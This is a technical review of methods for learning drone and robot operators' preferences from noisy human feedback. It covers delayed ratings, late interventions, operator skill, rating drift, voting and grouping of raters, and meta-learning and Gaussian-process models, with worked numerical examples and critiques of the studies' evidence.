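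They tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past four obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when it learned from both brain signals and basic task rewards. It never succeeded with the basic rewards alone, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with detailed rewards designed by engineers. The classifier was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so learning evidently doesn't require a perfect classifier. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) extends this work to an arm with seven joints and, like Kim and colleagues, varies how much weight the brain signal gets.

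However, the brain signals came from an older dataset of 12 people watching a different robot make mistakes, not from people watching the simulated arm. The test therefore shows that a robot can learn from brain signals of this quality, but not that people would respond the same way to an arm passing too close to a bottle. Even a reliable signal would show only that something looked wrong. An operator watching five drones might be reacting to any of them, or to something else in the room.

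People's own work is another source of implicit feedback. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot make pizza together. The robot passes ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. The person can also press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot does. The method, PIE, learns from both the button presses and the person's actions. If someone adds cheese when they could have added sauce, PIE treats adding cheese as preferred to the other available actions. Approving a robot's action likewise marks it as preferred to the alternatives, but disapproving shows only that some other action would have been better.

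Implicit feedback of this kind takes no extra attention, but it works only if the person's actions and the robot's depend on the same preferences. An operator provides little of it by watching a drone team and more by taking over a drone and steering it well clear of a wall. Such takeovers can also serve as training data for the robots.

In simulation, combining both kinds of feedback clearly improved PIE's estimates. With 21 real participants, the combination had the lowest average error, but the differences between the three types of feedback were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot's choices would have conflicted with the person's preferences slightly less often with implicit feedback alone (33%) than with the combination (36%). PIE learned from the participants' data only after the sessions, so the robot did not adapt while they worked.

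### What the two drone datasets contain

The datasets behind the two drone systems record preferred values, but they came about in different ways.

The 2021 dataset contains one sample for each of the roughly 20,000 artificial users that Huang and colleagues drew from their volunteers' ranges. For testing, they used 30 further samples, which they attribute to the volunteers in one part of the paper and to the user study and their own domain knowledge in another.

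The 2024 dataset is much smaller, with 1,764 samples from eight environments, but closer to real judgements. Each sample pairs a description of the situation with the preferred motion settings, and there are about 88 samples for each of the 20 volunteers. According to the paper's summary, the volunteers provided this feedback themselves. In the evaluation section, however, Huang and colleagues say only that they generated the dataset under the volunteers' guidance. It is therefore unclear how many values the volunteers stated directly, and whether they answered while the drones were flying. The timing matters because people may answer differently when they have to hurry as drones approach trees than when they have time to consider a picture of a forest.

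### What simulated operators can show

Researchers know exactly what a simulated operator prefers, so they can measure the model's error directly. When a real person's answer differs from the model's prediction, they may not be able to tell whether the prediction was wrong or the answer was careless. Simulation also lets them repeat the test thousands of times and give competing methods identical feedback. A method that cannot learn from a simulated operator who always answers correctly is unlikely to do better with people.

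Success is harder to interpret, as two of the studies above illustrate. Both measured the error in the learned preferences, first with simulated teachers and then with people. (The two tasks use different error scales.)

| Task | Teacher | Error with explicit corrections or buttons only | Error with the combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | simulated, one scene with a cone and a puddle | 0.59 (steering) | 0.08 |
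| Driving | 15 people, three scenes | 0.58 (steering) | 0.46 |
| Making pizza | simulated, 10 pizzas | 0.25 (buttons) | 0.15 |
| Making pizza | 21 people, 3 pizzas each | 1.01 (buttons) | 0.85 |

The combined method still had the lower average error with people, but its relative advantage shrank from 87% to 21% in driving and from 40% to 16% in pizza-making. Harder scenes and fewer pizzas explain part of the change. But in driving, the combined method's error was only 0.21 even in the hardest simulated scene, so the scenes alone don't explain the change.

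The simulated teachers were also more helpful than the real participants. Their spoken remarks matched the features that the car's software used. One real participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". The simulated pizza-maker judged every one of the robot's actions correctly. Real participants could press the buttons as rarely as they liked, and the robot occasionally had to remind them to press them.

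The rule for directional instructions also assumes an ideal operator, who knows the preferred value of every setting, notices any gap larger than 0.1 and never says "more" when "less" is right. The earthquake simulations can therefore show how quickly the model learns from correct instructions, but not how often a person watching five drones would give them.

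## Why the feedback is noisy and what can be done about it

Noise is the difference between the feedback an operator gives and the preference behind it. It has at least five sources. An operator can press the wrong button (a slip), respond too late, misjudge what the robots need, or gradually change the standard they rate by (drift). When several people give feedback, they may also want different things.

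Averaging more feedback reduces random error but not consistent bias. Suppose an operator wants the robots to move at 5 metres per second, and each answer misses by about 1, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so 25 answers bring it down to about 0.2. If the operator always answers 1 too high, the average stays at 6 however many answers are collected.

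| Source | Example | Effect of more feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | The operator presses "less" instead of "more" | Slips cancel out if most presses are right |
| Delay | A complaint about a wall arrives when the drones are already over a courtyard | The error stays, because feedback is always late and never early |
| Lack of skill | A novice sends a robot into a tunnel that is too narrow | Random misjudgements cancel out, but shared ones do not |
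| Drift | The same flight gets a good rating in the first minute and a poor one in the tenth | The average mixes old and new standards |
| Disagreement | One operator wants speed and another wants caution | The average becomes more exact but may suit nobody |

Disagreement is not an error on anyone's part. It becomes noise only when the software treats several people as one.

### Slips

The directional instructions in the earthquake system show how a mistaken press affects the correction. Huang and colleagues use steps of 0.1, and the operator stops correcting once the gap between the actual and desired values is no more than 0.1. Suppose the drones' speed is 0.5 below what the operator wants, and the drones fully adopt each new value. Four correct presses reduce the gap to 0.1, and the operator stops.

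Now suppose that one press in five goes the wrong way. The average movement per press is

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06

An operator who has to change the speed by 0.4 in steps of 0.1 needs four presses if none are wrong. Each mistake adds two presses, the wrong one and another to undo it. If p is the share of wrong presses, the average number needed is 4 / (1 − 2p). This gives five presses when 10% are wrong, about seven when 20% are wrong, ten when 30% are wrong and twenty when 40% are wrong. At 50%, the presses carry no information and the speed changes at random.

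A Gaussian process can account for occasional wrong presses with a noise term, but the robots still act on each one. A wrong press on obstacle distance brings the whole team closer to a wall. Doubling the step to 0.2 would close the same gap in two correct presses instead of four, but each wrong press would move the drones twice as far in the wrong direction. A hard limit on obstacle distance caps the damage from a wrong press without reducing the effect of correct ones.

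### Late responses

Suppose the drones fly too close to a wall and then cross an open courtyard. If the operator's complaint about the wall arrives when the drones are over the courtyard, software that links feedback to the current moment records it as a complaint about the courtyard. If courtyards often come after walls, further late complaints reinforce the mistake.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, an early method for training agents with live ratings. TAMER handles the delay between an action and its rating by dividing each rating among several recent moments. It learns to predict how a person will rate each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it does not add up future rewards, because the person watching can take an action's consequences into account. It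 only has to work out which action in the last few seconds the person meant. In Knox and Stone's experience, people can rate individual actions when several seconds pass between them, but not when the agent acts several times a second.

To divide a rating, TAMER needs a probability distribution for the person's delay. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies TAMER to a teacher's facial expressions, describes how this distribution determines the credit for each earlier time step. The version in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) uses a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that gives older moments very little credit. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, make a simpler assumption: every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. If the agent did something between times t₁ and t₂ and the rating arrives at time t, the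 weight for that behaviour is

w = probability that the delay lies between t − t₂ and t − t₁

Suppose a complaint arrives at 10 seconds. The drones flew along a street until 7.5 seconds, skimmed the wall until 8.5 seconds and have been over the courtyard since then. The software divides the complaint over the period from 6 to 9.8 seconds:

| Place | Time within the window | Share of the complaint |
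|---|---|---|
| Street | 1.5 s | 39% |
| Wall | 1.0 s | 26% |
| Courtyard | 1.3 s | 34% |

The wall gets the smallest share of the credit, even though it caused the complaint. The method works only over many ratings from varied surroundings, where walls appear before most complaints but streets and courtyards also appear before good ratings. Dividing the credit thus turns a systematic error into one that more data can reduce. But if every wall in town stands beside a courtyard, the software cannot determine which of them the operator dislikes.

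The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes two ways to apply the weights. The software can combine its predictions for several moments and compare the result with one rating, or it can combine several ratings into a single target for one moment.

This crude division of credit can be enough for a slow task. Warnell and colleagues used 15 minutes of feedback to train an agent that scored better than humans at a bowling video game. The method is less suitable for fast drones, which can cover about 30 metres within the 3.8-second window. The right window depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with GUIDE, they shortened the window to between 0.2 and 1 second for the two maze games.

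The earthquake system's update rule has no such correction and applies each instruction to the prediction for the current situation. Over a large open area this hardly matters, because the situation is still the same two seconds later. At the edge of a forest, however, the system could apply an instruction about open ground to its prediction for trees.

### Late interventions

Operators can also take over too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path. If the operator takes over just before it hits a tree, the recorded correction shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path. Operators may be late because they are distracted, because small errors become visible only as they add up, or because they have come to trust the robot to recover by itself.

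Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of the supervisor's delay with a simulated humanoid, using a program as the supervisor so that they could control the delay. They trained policies on equal amounts of correction data. The humanoid's average score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Early failures were about three times as frequent with long delays as with short ones.

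Their remedy is to have the supervisor say afterwards how late each intervention was, on a rough scale:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake and would soon have crashed, or had slowed down badly or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It was about to fail.
4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent a failure.

The software then uses the Bradley-Terry model to compare short stretches of behaviour and learn a penalty for each action. It treats a stretch that prompted an intervention as worse than one that did not, but only if the supervisor was at least as watchful during the stretch without an intervention. This condition is needed because a distracted supervisor may do nothing even when the robot is driving badly.

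People supervised a simulated car on a busy highway to test this method. After training, 34% of the car's runs ended in a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% when the software learned from interventions without the delay labels. Another method, which treats the moments just before every intervention as bad and earlier ones as good, failed in every run. Less accurate labels still helped, but the failure rate rose to 58% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the labels with the delay they had asked the supervisor to aim for. The gains were smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and an intersection (40% against 45%).

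These experiments used one car or one humanoid. The highway test involved more than 2,200 interventions, more than a drone operator is likely to provide in a mission. The supervisor can also add the labels after all the data has been collected. That suits a debriefing better than a flight, and the labels would improve the next mission rather than the current one.

### Lack of skill

Some operators press the button they intended, and in good time, but misjudge what the robot needs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced.

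Everyone saw the same four recordings. In three of them the robot eventually got stuck, once in a narrow tunnel, once at a dead end and once near an obstacle on a slope. In the fourth, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Participants could intervene once in each recording by placing a waypoint, a position on the map for the robot to drive to. Jiang and colleagues then simulated what the robot would have done next.

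Novices intervened earliest, typically when the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle. Intermediate and experienced participants gave it more time to recover and acted closer to the planned point of failure. Most people in all three groups placed the waypoint near the robot, but the groups differed in the direction they chose. Experienced participants directed the robot away from the problem, and their waypoints varied little. Novices and intermediates often caused detours by pointing it in an unhelpful direction. In the first scenario, they sent it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty.

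With help from novices, the robot did not cover significantly more ground than it did alone, but it did cover more with help from the other two groups. In the scenario with two tunnels, however, the robot did better alone, because its mistake came late and only a few participants recognised it.

People's confidence is also an unreliable guide to the quality of their advice. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Software that gave more weight to confident operators would favor novices over intermediates, whose interventions worked better.

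The experienced group was very small. The statistical tests appear to treat the 108 interventions as independent, even though each person made four, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels would indicate. Participants could intervene only once per scenario, and novices may do better if they can correct a bad waypoint.

Collecting more feedback from novices would reduce the scatter in their waypoints but would not help where most of them make the same mistake. If ten novices all think the narrow tunnel is the way out, their average waypoint still leads into it.

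Zhu and colleagues found that delayed corrections made worse training data, but the experienced participants in the CSIRO study often waited on purpose. A late intervention can therefore be a sign of either distraction or patience. You can't tell which from the timing alone, so it is a good idea to ask the operator afterwards.

### Drift within one person's ratings

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that a trainer's standard is "a moving target", because people expect more as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. A related problem, described in the survey of intrinsic feedback, is that TAMER tends to forget what it has learned when similar situations receive different ratings.

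Ji and Chen looked for such inconsistencies in the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants. Each rating belongs to a clip of three images and the agent's actions. They used an image-recognition network to arrange the clips on a chart, with similar clips close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings in the two maze games, though the pattern was less clear in bowling. They also found pairs of clips that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart and had very different ratings.

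The chart is good evidence that the ratings were inconsistent, but weaker evidence that people's standards rose. It doesn't show whether ratings for the same behaviour fell steadily over time, and slips and varying delays could produce a similar chart.

Drift is a particular problem for GUIDE because its reward model uses regression to predict the numerical ratings. Suppose a person rates a step into a promising corridor +0.6 and a step into a dead end +0.2. Eight minutes later, the person expects more and rates the same two steps +0.1 and −0.3. The person rates the corridor 0.4 higher both times. But a learning agent will enter dead ends mostly at the beginning and corridors mostly at the end. The training data will then contain many dead ends rated +0.2 and many corridors rated +0.1, so the model will predict higher ratings for dead ends.

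A slow shift in a person's rating standard hardly affects Pref-GUIDE, because it compares ratings only within short windows, where the shift changes both ratings in a pair about equally. Each window holds 10 consecutive ratings, or 5 seconds of feedback, which gives 45 pairs to compare. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as "no preference". Pref-GUIDE then trains a reward model for that person on these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

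The 45 comparisons in a window are not independent. Each rating appears in nine of them, so one careless rating can distort a fifth of the comparisons.

Ji and Chen tested Pref-GUIDE on the part of training after people stop rating, which lasts 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. When trained on feedback from the 15 people who scored best on GUIDE's cognitive tests, the individual version of Pref-GUIDE did better than regression in all three games. Removing either the short windows or the "no preference" margin made the agents perform worse.

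With feedback from all 50 people, however, the individual version did slightly worse than regression in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen blame the biases and noise of less reliable raters. Short windows compensate for slow changes in a person's standard, but they can't correct ratings from someone who isn't paying attention. The method also uses the same window and margin for everyone, although some people's standards may change faster than others'. Ji and Chen suggest a warm-up phase to find suitable values for each person.

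### Voting across people

The second version of Pref-GUIDE uses the other raters' feedback to correct each person's errors. It trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, then uses every model to compare the clips in everyone's pairs. It averages the models' votes into a label between 0 and 1. If 38 of the 50 models score clip A higher, a simple average is 0.76. It then trains a new reward model on these labels.

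Voting gave the best results in all three games, both with the top 15 raters and with all 50. In the two maze games, it even did better than a detailed reward that experts had designed from distances and explored area. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group and contributed 29% to 30% of the winning votes, so voting didn't work by ignoring the weaker raters. It probably worked because different people made different mistakes, which largely cancelled out.

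Ji and Chen also tried training one model on everyone's combined data. This worked better in bowling but worse in the maze games, where similar clips had conflicting labels. Majority voting was also less effective than averaging, because it gives a 26-to-24 vote the same label as a unanimous one.

All of this was done with simulated agents, not robot teams. Voting also needs feedback from many people, so a drone operator would benefit only if others had already rated similar flights. More importantly, everyone in the experiment had the same goal, whether that was to knock down pins, find the treasure or catch the other player.

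Averaging works less well when people have different aims. Suppose five drones are approaching a 12-metre gap between two buildings. A bold operator wants them to fly through the gap side by side, 2 metres apart. That formation is 8 metres wide, so it fits. A cautious operator wants them 5 metres apart and would send them around the buildings. The average spacing is 3.5 metres, which makes the formation 14 metres wide. It no longer fits through the gap, and the drones are still closer together than the cautious operator wants.

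Voting on clips of the two routes causes a different problem. With one bold and one cautious voter, the label is 0.5, the same as if neither cared. The reward model then scores the routes equally, even though both operators feel strongly about the choice. With 35 bold voters and 15 cautious ones, the label is 0.7. A policy trained to maximise the resulting reward will choose the gap every time, not 70% of the time, so the cautious operators never get the route they prefer.

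### Grouping people by preference

Instead of combining everyone, software can look for groups of people with similar preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, present a method for this called PREC. Each user labels short clips of a robot's behaviour as good or bad. PREC first learns to describe the robot's movements from everyone's clips, without using the labels, so that errors in the labels cannot affect this step. It then alternates between two tasks:

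1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
2. It retrains each group's reward model, mainly on the labels of its own members.

Users outside the group also count in the second task, but with a twentieth of the weight. This gives a very small group enough data to learn from.

The assignment depends on how probable the operator's labels are under each group's model. Suppose a cautious group's model gives each of an operator's labels a probability of 0.8, while a bold group's model gives each a probability of 0.4. Five such labels are together (0.8 / 0.4)⁵ = 32 times as probable under the cautious group's model. If both groups were equally likely at the start, the probability that the operator belongs to the cautious group is then 32/33, or about 97%. In principle, a new operator could join an existing group after a handful of labels, although real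 labels would rarely separate the groups so clearly.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated bodies that walk or run, with 30 artificial users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. The users gave different weights to three qualities. For two of the bodies, these were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. PREC trained one policy for each group of users, and Kim and colleagues scored the policy each user received by that user's own criteria. They looked at the average score, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and a combined measure that penalises inequality.

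With three or five groups, PREC had the highest scores on all three measures for all four bodies when the labels contained no errors. The advantage largely remained when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Grouping users is a compromise between a single model for everyone, which had to learn from contradictory labels, and a separate model for each user, which had too few labels.

Having only three or five policies also lets engineers test each one thoroughly before anyone uses it, which would be difficult with a new policy for every user. Kim and colleagues mention medical exoskeletons, which have to meet US requirements for software validation and risk analysis. A rescue service might also want to test every policy its drones could use.

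The aggressive, medium and reserved profiles in the earthquake study are also groups, but Huang and colleagues defined them in advance. A method like PREC could find groups from the operators' own labels, and these might include one that the three profiles leave out, operators who put task quality first. Someone would still have to choose the number of groups, and an operator whose preferences lie between two groups would get an imperfect match.

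The tests of PREC used simulated users and robots. The simulated users all judged clips by a weighted sum of the same three qualities, which makes them easier to group than real people, who may notice different things. The results support grouping users when they have stable, distinct preferences, but don't show how often drone operators have such preferences.

One way to choose between voting and grouping is to show people the same situation twice. If one person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different people, most of the variation is noise and voting makes sense. If each person answers consistently but people differ from each other, grouping is better, because voting would hide real differences in preference.

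### Imitating human errors in simulation

Most tests of these methods use simulated raters, so the results depend on what kinds of errors those raters make. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, developed a set of error types that other researchers, including Kim and colleagues, have adopted. They start with a perfect rater, who always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and then change one thing at a time:

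- The *stochastic* rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so errors are common when two clips are similar and rare when one is much better.
- The *mistake* rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The *myopic* rater pays more attention to the end of a clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so a moment ten steps before the end has only about a third of the weight of the last one.
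- The *equal* rater calls two clips equally good if their total rewards are close.
- The *skip* rater declines to answer if neither clip shows enough good behaviour.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on four simulated tasks, two with walkers and two with a robot arm. Both methods worked fairly well with the equal and skip raters. For a four-legged walker, these raters' answers were more useful than those of a perfect rater who always had to pick a winner. But both methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistake raters, who can give wrong answers.

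Labeling mistakes can evidently do considerable harm before they average out. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, unexpected labels change the scores most. If the scores for two clips differ by 3, a wrong label changes them about 20 times as much as a correct one. With enough comparisons, the correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones, but people can provide only a limited number. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, but found that it didn't solve the problem.

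The B-Pref error types cover slips and some kinds of hesitation, but little else. Raters compare finished clips, so there is no delay between a behaviour and the response to it. They all judge by one fixed reward, so their standards neither change over time nor differ from one another. The myopic rater has a systematic bias, but no rater misunderstands the task as the novices did when they sent the robot into a narrow tunnel. Raters also don't make more errors as they get tired or have more robots to watch.

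Kim and colleagues adapted the five types to labels for single clips and applied a randomly chosen type to each label. They added disagreement by giving their artificial users different preferences, but these preferences never changed, and the labels were never late. A more demanding simulation of live feedback could delay each answer by a second or two, long enough for the drones to reach a different kind of terrain. It could also raise the rater's standard as the team improves.

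## Learning a preference model from noisy feedback

During a mission, an operator gives a preference model only a few answers, and some of them will be wrong. The two Kent State systems each address one of these problems. Meta Preference Learning, the 2021 earthquake system, adapts to a new operator after a few instructions but treats every instruction as correct. PLBA, the 2024 flood system, estimates how reliable each answer is but doesn't distinguish between operators.

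### Practising on simulated users

The earthquake system's preference model is a neural network. It takes in the drones' positions, speeds and accelerations, along with the positions of obstacles and targets, and outputs the preferred values for the four motion settings. The network's many adjustable numbers, or parameters, are together called θ. Training a network from scratch takes far more examples than an operator could give in flight. Huang and colleagues also decided against reinforcement learning, because preference models based on it need a huge number of interventions to adapt to a new user.

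The preference model is trained by meta-learning, in which it repeatedly adapts to simulated users. The goal is to find starting parameters that a few instructions can adapt to any one user's preferences. Each round of training uses ten users and two updates.

The *inner update* adapts the network to one person. For each user i, the software copies the network and adjusts the copy to that user's instructions:

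θ_i′ = θ − α × ∇L_i(θ)

The loss L_i is half the squared distance between the values the user wants and the values the network predicts. The gradient ∇L_i is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and α sets the step size. The copy's parameters therefore move a short way in the direction that reduces the loss for this user.

The *outer update* improves the starting point. The software tests each adapted copy on further samples from the same user, which the inner update did not use, and adds up the losses. It then changes the original parameters θ to make this sum smaller:

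minimise over θ: the sum of L_i(θ_i′) on the unused samples

The starting parameters don't have to predict anyone's preferences well. They only have to lead to good predictions after the inner update.

Suppose a model starts by predicting 6 metres per second over open ground and 4 near obstacles. A new operator wants 7 and 5, but gives instructions only over open ground. If the model stores the two speeds separately, it will learn to predict 7 and 4. If it stores one speed for the operator's general style and a fixed reduction of 2 near obstacles, it will predict 7 and 5. Both versions start with the same predictions, but the second does better on unused samples from near obstacles, so the outer update moves the model towards that version.

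This shortcut assumes that new operators differ from each other in the same way as the simulated ones. An operator who likes to fly fast over a lake but very slowly beside buildings would ask for more speed over the lake and get more speed beside the buildings too. The operator would then have to correct the setting where an error is most dangerous.

Huang and colleagues tried two standard meta-learning algorithms. MAML carries out the outer update as described above, which requires calculating how the adapted copies depend on the starting parameters. Reptile avoids this calculation. It moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the average of the adapted copies:

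θ ← θ + β × average of (θ_i′ − θ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 5 and three copies end up at 6.2, 5.3 and 4.1. The average change is 0.2, so with β = 0.5 the new starting value is 5.1. After many rounds, the starting value settles a short distance from what each user needs.

In flight, only the adaptation to the current operator remains, and each "more" or "less" gives the network a new label to learn from.

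### How fast the earthquake system adapted

Huang and colleagues tested the trained network on 30 more preferences. After two updates, the loss was below 0.05 with both MAML and Reptile, but still above 0.05 for preference models trained without meta-learning.

The paper gives no units for this loss. If the loss follows the formula above and every setting runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to an error of about 0.16 in each of the four settings. That would be an error of 0.8 metres per second in speed, almost 5 metres in height and half a metre in distance to obstacles. The speed and height errors are probably tolerable after two updates, but half a metre is a lot for an operator who wants the drones to stay 1 metre from a wall.

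With meta-learning, the operator had to keep correcting the team for an average of 12.6 ± 3.7 steps per correction phase before it flew as desired, compared with 21.9 ± 17 steps without meta-learning, a reduction of 42%. Meta-learning also reduced the average number of correction phases for aggressive, medium and reserved preferences, over ten experiments for each.

The large spread in the second figure makes the comparison less certain. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations and each average comes from ten phases, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 steps. The difference is 9.3 steps, less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With thirty phases per average, the standard error would be about 3.2 steps and the result would be fairly solid. Huang and colleagues don't say how many phases they averaged.

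A phase cannot last fewer than zero steps, so a spread of 17 around an average of 21.9 suggests that a few phases were very long. In the one phase the paper shows in detail, meta-learning saved only 2 steps. The main benefit of meta-learning may be preventing the occasional very long correction, which would still help someone watching five drones.

None of these tests included wrong instructions. If each step is one press of "more" or "less" and one press in five is wrong, the average phase would grow from 12.6 steps to 21, about as long as error-free phases without meta-learning.

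The test preferences also came from the three profiles used in training, so the results show fast adaptation only to a new person who fits one of those profiles.

### Predicting from similar places

For the flood system, the Kent State group replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process because they consider neural networks too sensitive to noisy feedback. The Gaussian process maps the numbers that describe the situation to the preferred values of the five motion settings.

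A Gaussian process starts with a rough expectation and adjusts it using earlier answers, giving more weight to answers from similar situations. PLBA measures similarity with the squared exponential function:

similarity = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

Here d is the distance between two situations when their features are treated as coordinates, and ℓ determines how quickly similarity decreases as d grows. Two identical situations have a similarity of 1, and two very different ones have a similarity close to 0.

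Suppose the model expects a preferred speed of 5 metres per second, with a variance of 4. An operator then asks for 7 over a river, and the noise in that answer has a variance of 0.25. With a single earlier answer, the prediction for a new place is

5 + similarity × 4 / (4 + 0.25) × (7 − 5)

The table uses invented distances and sets ℓ to 1.

| New place | Distance from the river case | Similarity | Predicted speed (m/s) | Predictive variance |
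|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same stretch of river | 0 | 1.00 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Park | 0.5 | 0.88 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Narrow street | 2 | 0.14 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

The answer about the river is nearly as useful in the park. In the narrow street, the prediction stays close to the original 5 and the variance close to the original 4, so the variance still indicates that the prediction is a guess.

PLBA also links the five settings by building each one as a weighted sum of a few shared hidden functions. If one hidden function represents boldness, it might have a weight of 1 for speed and −0.5 for obstacle distance. When an operator wants to fly 1 metre per second faster than expected, the model would also predict half a metre less distance to obstacles. This makes better use of each answer, but it carries the same risk as the shortcut in meta-learning, since some operators want to fly fast and keep well away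 from walls.

### Giving answers different weights

An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that all answers are equally noisy. In PLBA, the variance of the noise depends on the situation:

noise variance = exp(α + βᵀx)

The vector x describes the situation, and βᵀx is a weighted sum of its features. The exponential function keeps the variance above zero. Each of the five settings has its own α and β (unrelated to the step sizes in meta-learning), which the software learns from the data. If answers about speed vary widely in one kind of situation, the estimated noise there rises and each answer counts for less.

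Suppose noise depends only on how fast the drones are flying when the operator answers, on a scale from 0 for slow to 1 for fast. With α = −1.39 and β = 1.39, the noise variance is 0.25 at the slow end, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the fast end.

Now the drones reach the edge of a wood, where the model again starts from 5 metres per second with a variance of 4. It has two earlier answers from practically identical terrain. One operator asked for 4 while the drones were flying slowly, and another asked for 6 while they were flying fast. The model weights each value by 1 divided by its variance:

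| Source | Speed (m/s) | Variance | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial expectation | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Reliable answer | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 76% |
| Unreliable answer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 19% |

The prediction is

(0.25 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 6) / 5.25 = 4.43 metres per second

and its variance is 1 / 5.25, or 0.19. If the model trusted both answers equally, they would cancel out and the prediction would stay at 5.0. The difference of more than half a metre per second comes entirely from the estimated noise.

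The model lets noise vary with the situation but not with the operator, so a careful operator and a distracted one get the same weight in the same street. It treats errors in the five settings as independent, although an operator in a hurry may get several wrong at once. It also assumes that errors average out to zero, so it cannot correct a bias that all operators share.

### Reducing the computation

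An exact Gaussian process has to relate every combination of sample and setting to every other. With PLBA's 1,764 samples and five settings, this requires an 8,820-by-8,820 matrix, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of rows. A modern computer can easily do the calculation once, but training repeats it many times, and a live system keeps adding answers.

PLBA therefore summarises the data with *inducing points*, a smaller set of representative cases. The software adjusts them until predictions based on them are close to those based on the full data. The Kent State group doesn't say how many it used. With 100 points, the table would have 500 rows, and the most expensive step would take less work by a factor of

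(1,764 / 100)³ ≈ 5,500

The table would shrink from about 78 million entries to 250,000 and lose some detail. A hundred cases can represent rivers, parks and ordinary streets well, but they may not capture an unusual spot, such as a gap under a damaged bridge.

### Results of the flood simulation

The Kent State group compared PLBA with a neural network and with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and outputs. After five updates, PLBA's loss was below 0.05, while both alternatives had losses above 1.00.

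The size of this gap depends as much on the alternatives as on PLBA. The units are again missing, but two ways of scaling the data are common. If each setting runs from 0 to 1, a model that always guesses the middle is never off by more than 0.5, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. If the group instead scaled the settings to have a variance of 1, a model that always guesses the average has a mean squared error of 1. On either scale, a mean squared error above 1.00 would mean that the alternatives had learned almost nothing after five updates.

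This makes them weak baselines. Linear regression doesn't need to learn in small steps, because a standard formula gives the best fit to all the available data at once. A neural network usually needs many more than five updates. The test is evidence that PLBA learns quickly, but a fairer one would give each method the same answers and let it train fully. It would also include the group's earlier system, which was built for fast adaptation, and an ordinary Gaussian process with constant noise. Without the ordinary Gaussian process, it is unclear how much of PLBA's success comes from its varying noise and how much from using a Gaussian process at all.

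The group also tested how well a model trained in one environment works in another after a single update. When the drones moved from a river to a park, the prediction error was about 0.3. When they moved from a narrow street to the park, it was about 0.5. The lower error for the move from the river is expected because the park is more similar to the river than to the street in the features the model uses.

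Errors also fell with greater similarity for the linear and neural models, so this pattern is not specific to Gaussian processes. PLBA's errors were about 0.5 lower than theirs. The river and street figures each come from a single example, with no measure of spread. Still, they support collecting feedback before a mission from places that resemble the disaster site, even if they are few.

Both Kent State studies mainly measure how closely the model predicts a preferred value. They don't report whether the drones found more victims, finished sooner or had fewer near-collisions. A speed error of 0.8 metres per second adds the same amount to the loss over a lake as in an alley, but it is likely to damage a drone only in the alley. Accurate predictions also help only to the extent that the preferences are sensible.

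### When disagreement counts as noise

Because PLBA's inputs don't identify the operator, its noise term has to absorb disagreement between the volunteers as well as each person's errors.

In the forest example, half of the 20 volunteers want 4 metres per second and half want 6. Even if everyone states their preference exactly, the answers have a variance of 1, which the model learns as noise. After one answer from each volunteer, it predicts 5 with a variance of about 0.05. This small variance shows how precisely the model has estimated the group's average, so it doesn't imply that the next operator wants 5.

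Then an operator who wants 4 takes over and says so. Because the model treats the answer as noisy, its prediction for similar places moves only from 5 to 4.95. Lowering it to 4.5 would take 20 identical answers. If the noise variance reflected only the operator's own inconsistency and were 0.05, one answer would lower the prediction to 4.5.

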